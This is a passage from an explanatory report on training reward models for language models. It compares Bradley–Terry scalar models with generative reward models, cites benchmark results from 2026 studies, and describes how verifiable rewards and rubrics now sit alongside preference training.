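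Sun and colleagues' per-response classifier matched or beat Bradley–Terry on noisy simulated labels, which suggests that pairs aren't essential. Lambert considers outcome reward models a relatively niche area. He also points out that pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one and training on the difference between their scores still uses a Bradley–Terry model.

### Reward models that write before they judge

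A generative reward model is a language model that reads one or more responses, writes an assessment, and then gives a verdict. An ordinary reward model is called scalar because it outputs only a number.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* trained generative models on the same pairs and from the same language model as the others. One learned to write an explanation like those the annotators had given for their choices, followed by a verdict. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 91.5% for plain Bradley–Terry. A version that gave only the verdict scored 90.0%, so imitating the explanations made the model worse. The researchers warn that a larger or more structured set of explanations might change the result. Generative models also take more computation to run, since each verdict can take hundreds of tokens, while a scalar score takes about as much computation as generating one token.

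Later generative models learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched the human choice. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) improve on this method and argue against Bradley–Terry training. They say a label records which response won but not why, so a scalar model must rely on patterns across the dataset. If the better responses are often polite and detailed, it may reward politeness and detail where they don't matter. They add that such a model can't reason through a maths problem, so it may judge a solution by how detailed it looks. They conclude that Bradley–Terry suits only qualities that matter everywhere and are visible on the surface, such as style.

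These objections concern the training labels and the model's architecture rather than the loss. Any loss that learns only from which response won has the same problem with missing reasons, whatever its shape. The team also found this problem in generative models. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for about 26% of its correct verdicts, and RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model, did so for 44%. Gemini 2.5 Pro itself judged the reasons by comparing them with human-written ones. The objection about reasoning applies to models that score a response in one pass. A model could write out its reasoning before giving a score, and a developer could still train that score with the Bradley–Terry loss.

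NVIDIA's plain Bradley–Terry model is also a counterexample to the claim about maths, at least on one benchmark. It scored 97.9% on the RewardBench category that pairs correct answers to maths and coding questions with incorrect ones. But it may have relied on surface clues that gave away the wrong answers, so the result isn't conclusive.

The Alibaba team compared scalar and generative reward models on seven test sets. Three scalar models with 8 billion parameters averaged 66% to 69%, while the team's own 7-billion-parameter generative model averaged 63%. (The team reports 64.8% for this model, but its seven scores average 63.4%.) At 32 billion parameters, their generative model averaged 73.0%, slightly above the 71.8% of a scalar model with 70 billion. They infer that generative models gain more from size. But other developers built the scalar models from different language models and data,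 and at least one of those models was trained by regression, so the comparison can't show what the Bradley–Terry loss contributed.

Their controlled experiment used only generative models and changed the supervision. Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter model for reasons that matched human ones, as well as for the right verdict, raised its average from 61.6% to 63.4%. This supports the complaint that a choice alone carries too little information. In September 2026, Lambert still found that generative reward models tend to trail scalar ones on benchmarks.

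### What developers use now

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert still treats Bradley–Terry as the standard. He reports that many popular projects had modified the loss without agreeing on one better version. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the plain loss the default objective for training on preference pairs.

New research still used the Bradley–Terry loss in 2026. *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026) trains models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with the plain loss to judge how well a tutor responds to a pupil's mistake. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each user, which keeps the logistic curve but drops the assumption that one score can serve every user.

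The larger change since 2022 is that language models now also learn from other rewards. Lambert divides the training after a model's initial training on text into imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the answer to a maths problem or runs the model's code. The reward can be 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the training needs no reward model or assumption about human choice. Lambert lists Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1 among the systems that established this method.

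Written rubrics extend the idea to tasks without a single correct answer. A rubric lists criteria for one prompt, such as recommending the right medicine and warning about its side effects. A language model checks a response against each criterion, and the reward can be the share of criteria met. This also avoids comparisons, but the choice and weighting of the criteria then determine what is rewarded, as people's preferences do in a reward model.

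Checkable rewards have therefore taken over tasks where success is easy to define, while preference training still handles style and other qualities that are hard to specify. Lambert describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as now just one part of the training process, but still the dominant method within preference training. He doesn't estimate each part's share of the total training.

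Bradley–Terry can also be useful when a program supplies the main reward. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with AI agents that write software, whose attempts at a task may all pass the tests or all fail them. To separate attempts with the same outcome, the method compares them in pairs and fits a weighted Bradley–Terry model to the results. For eight attempts, it makes 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair. The model estimates a score for each attempt from several comparisons, much as Bradley and Terry did for food samples in 1952.

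OpenAI and Anthropic published their reward-model losses in 2022, but they and Google disclose little about how they train their current flagship models. Lambert says the leading research is often hidden inside large technology companies. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies still use the plain loss, how they combine human preferences with AI judgements and checkable answers, or whether they have run larger comparisons of the alternatives than those published.
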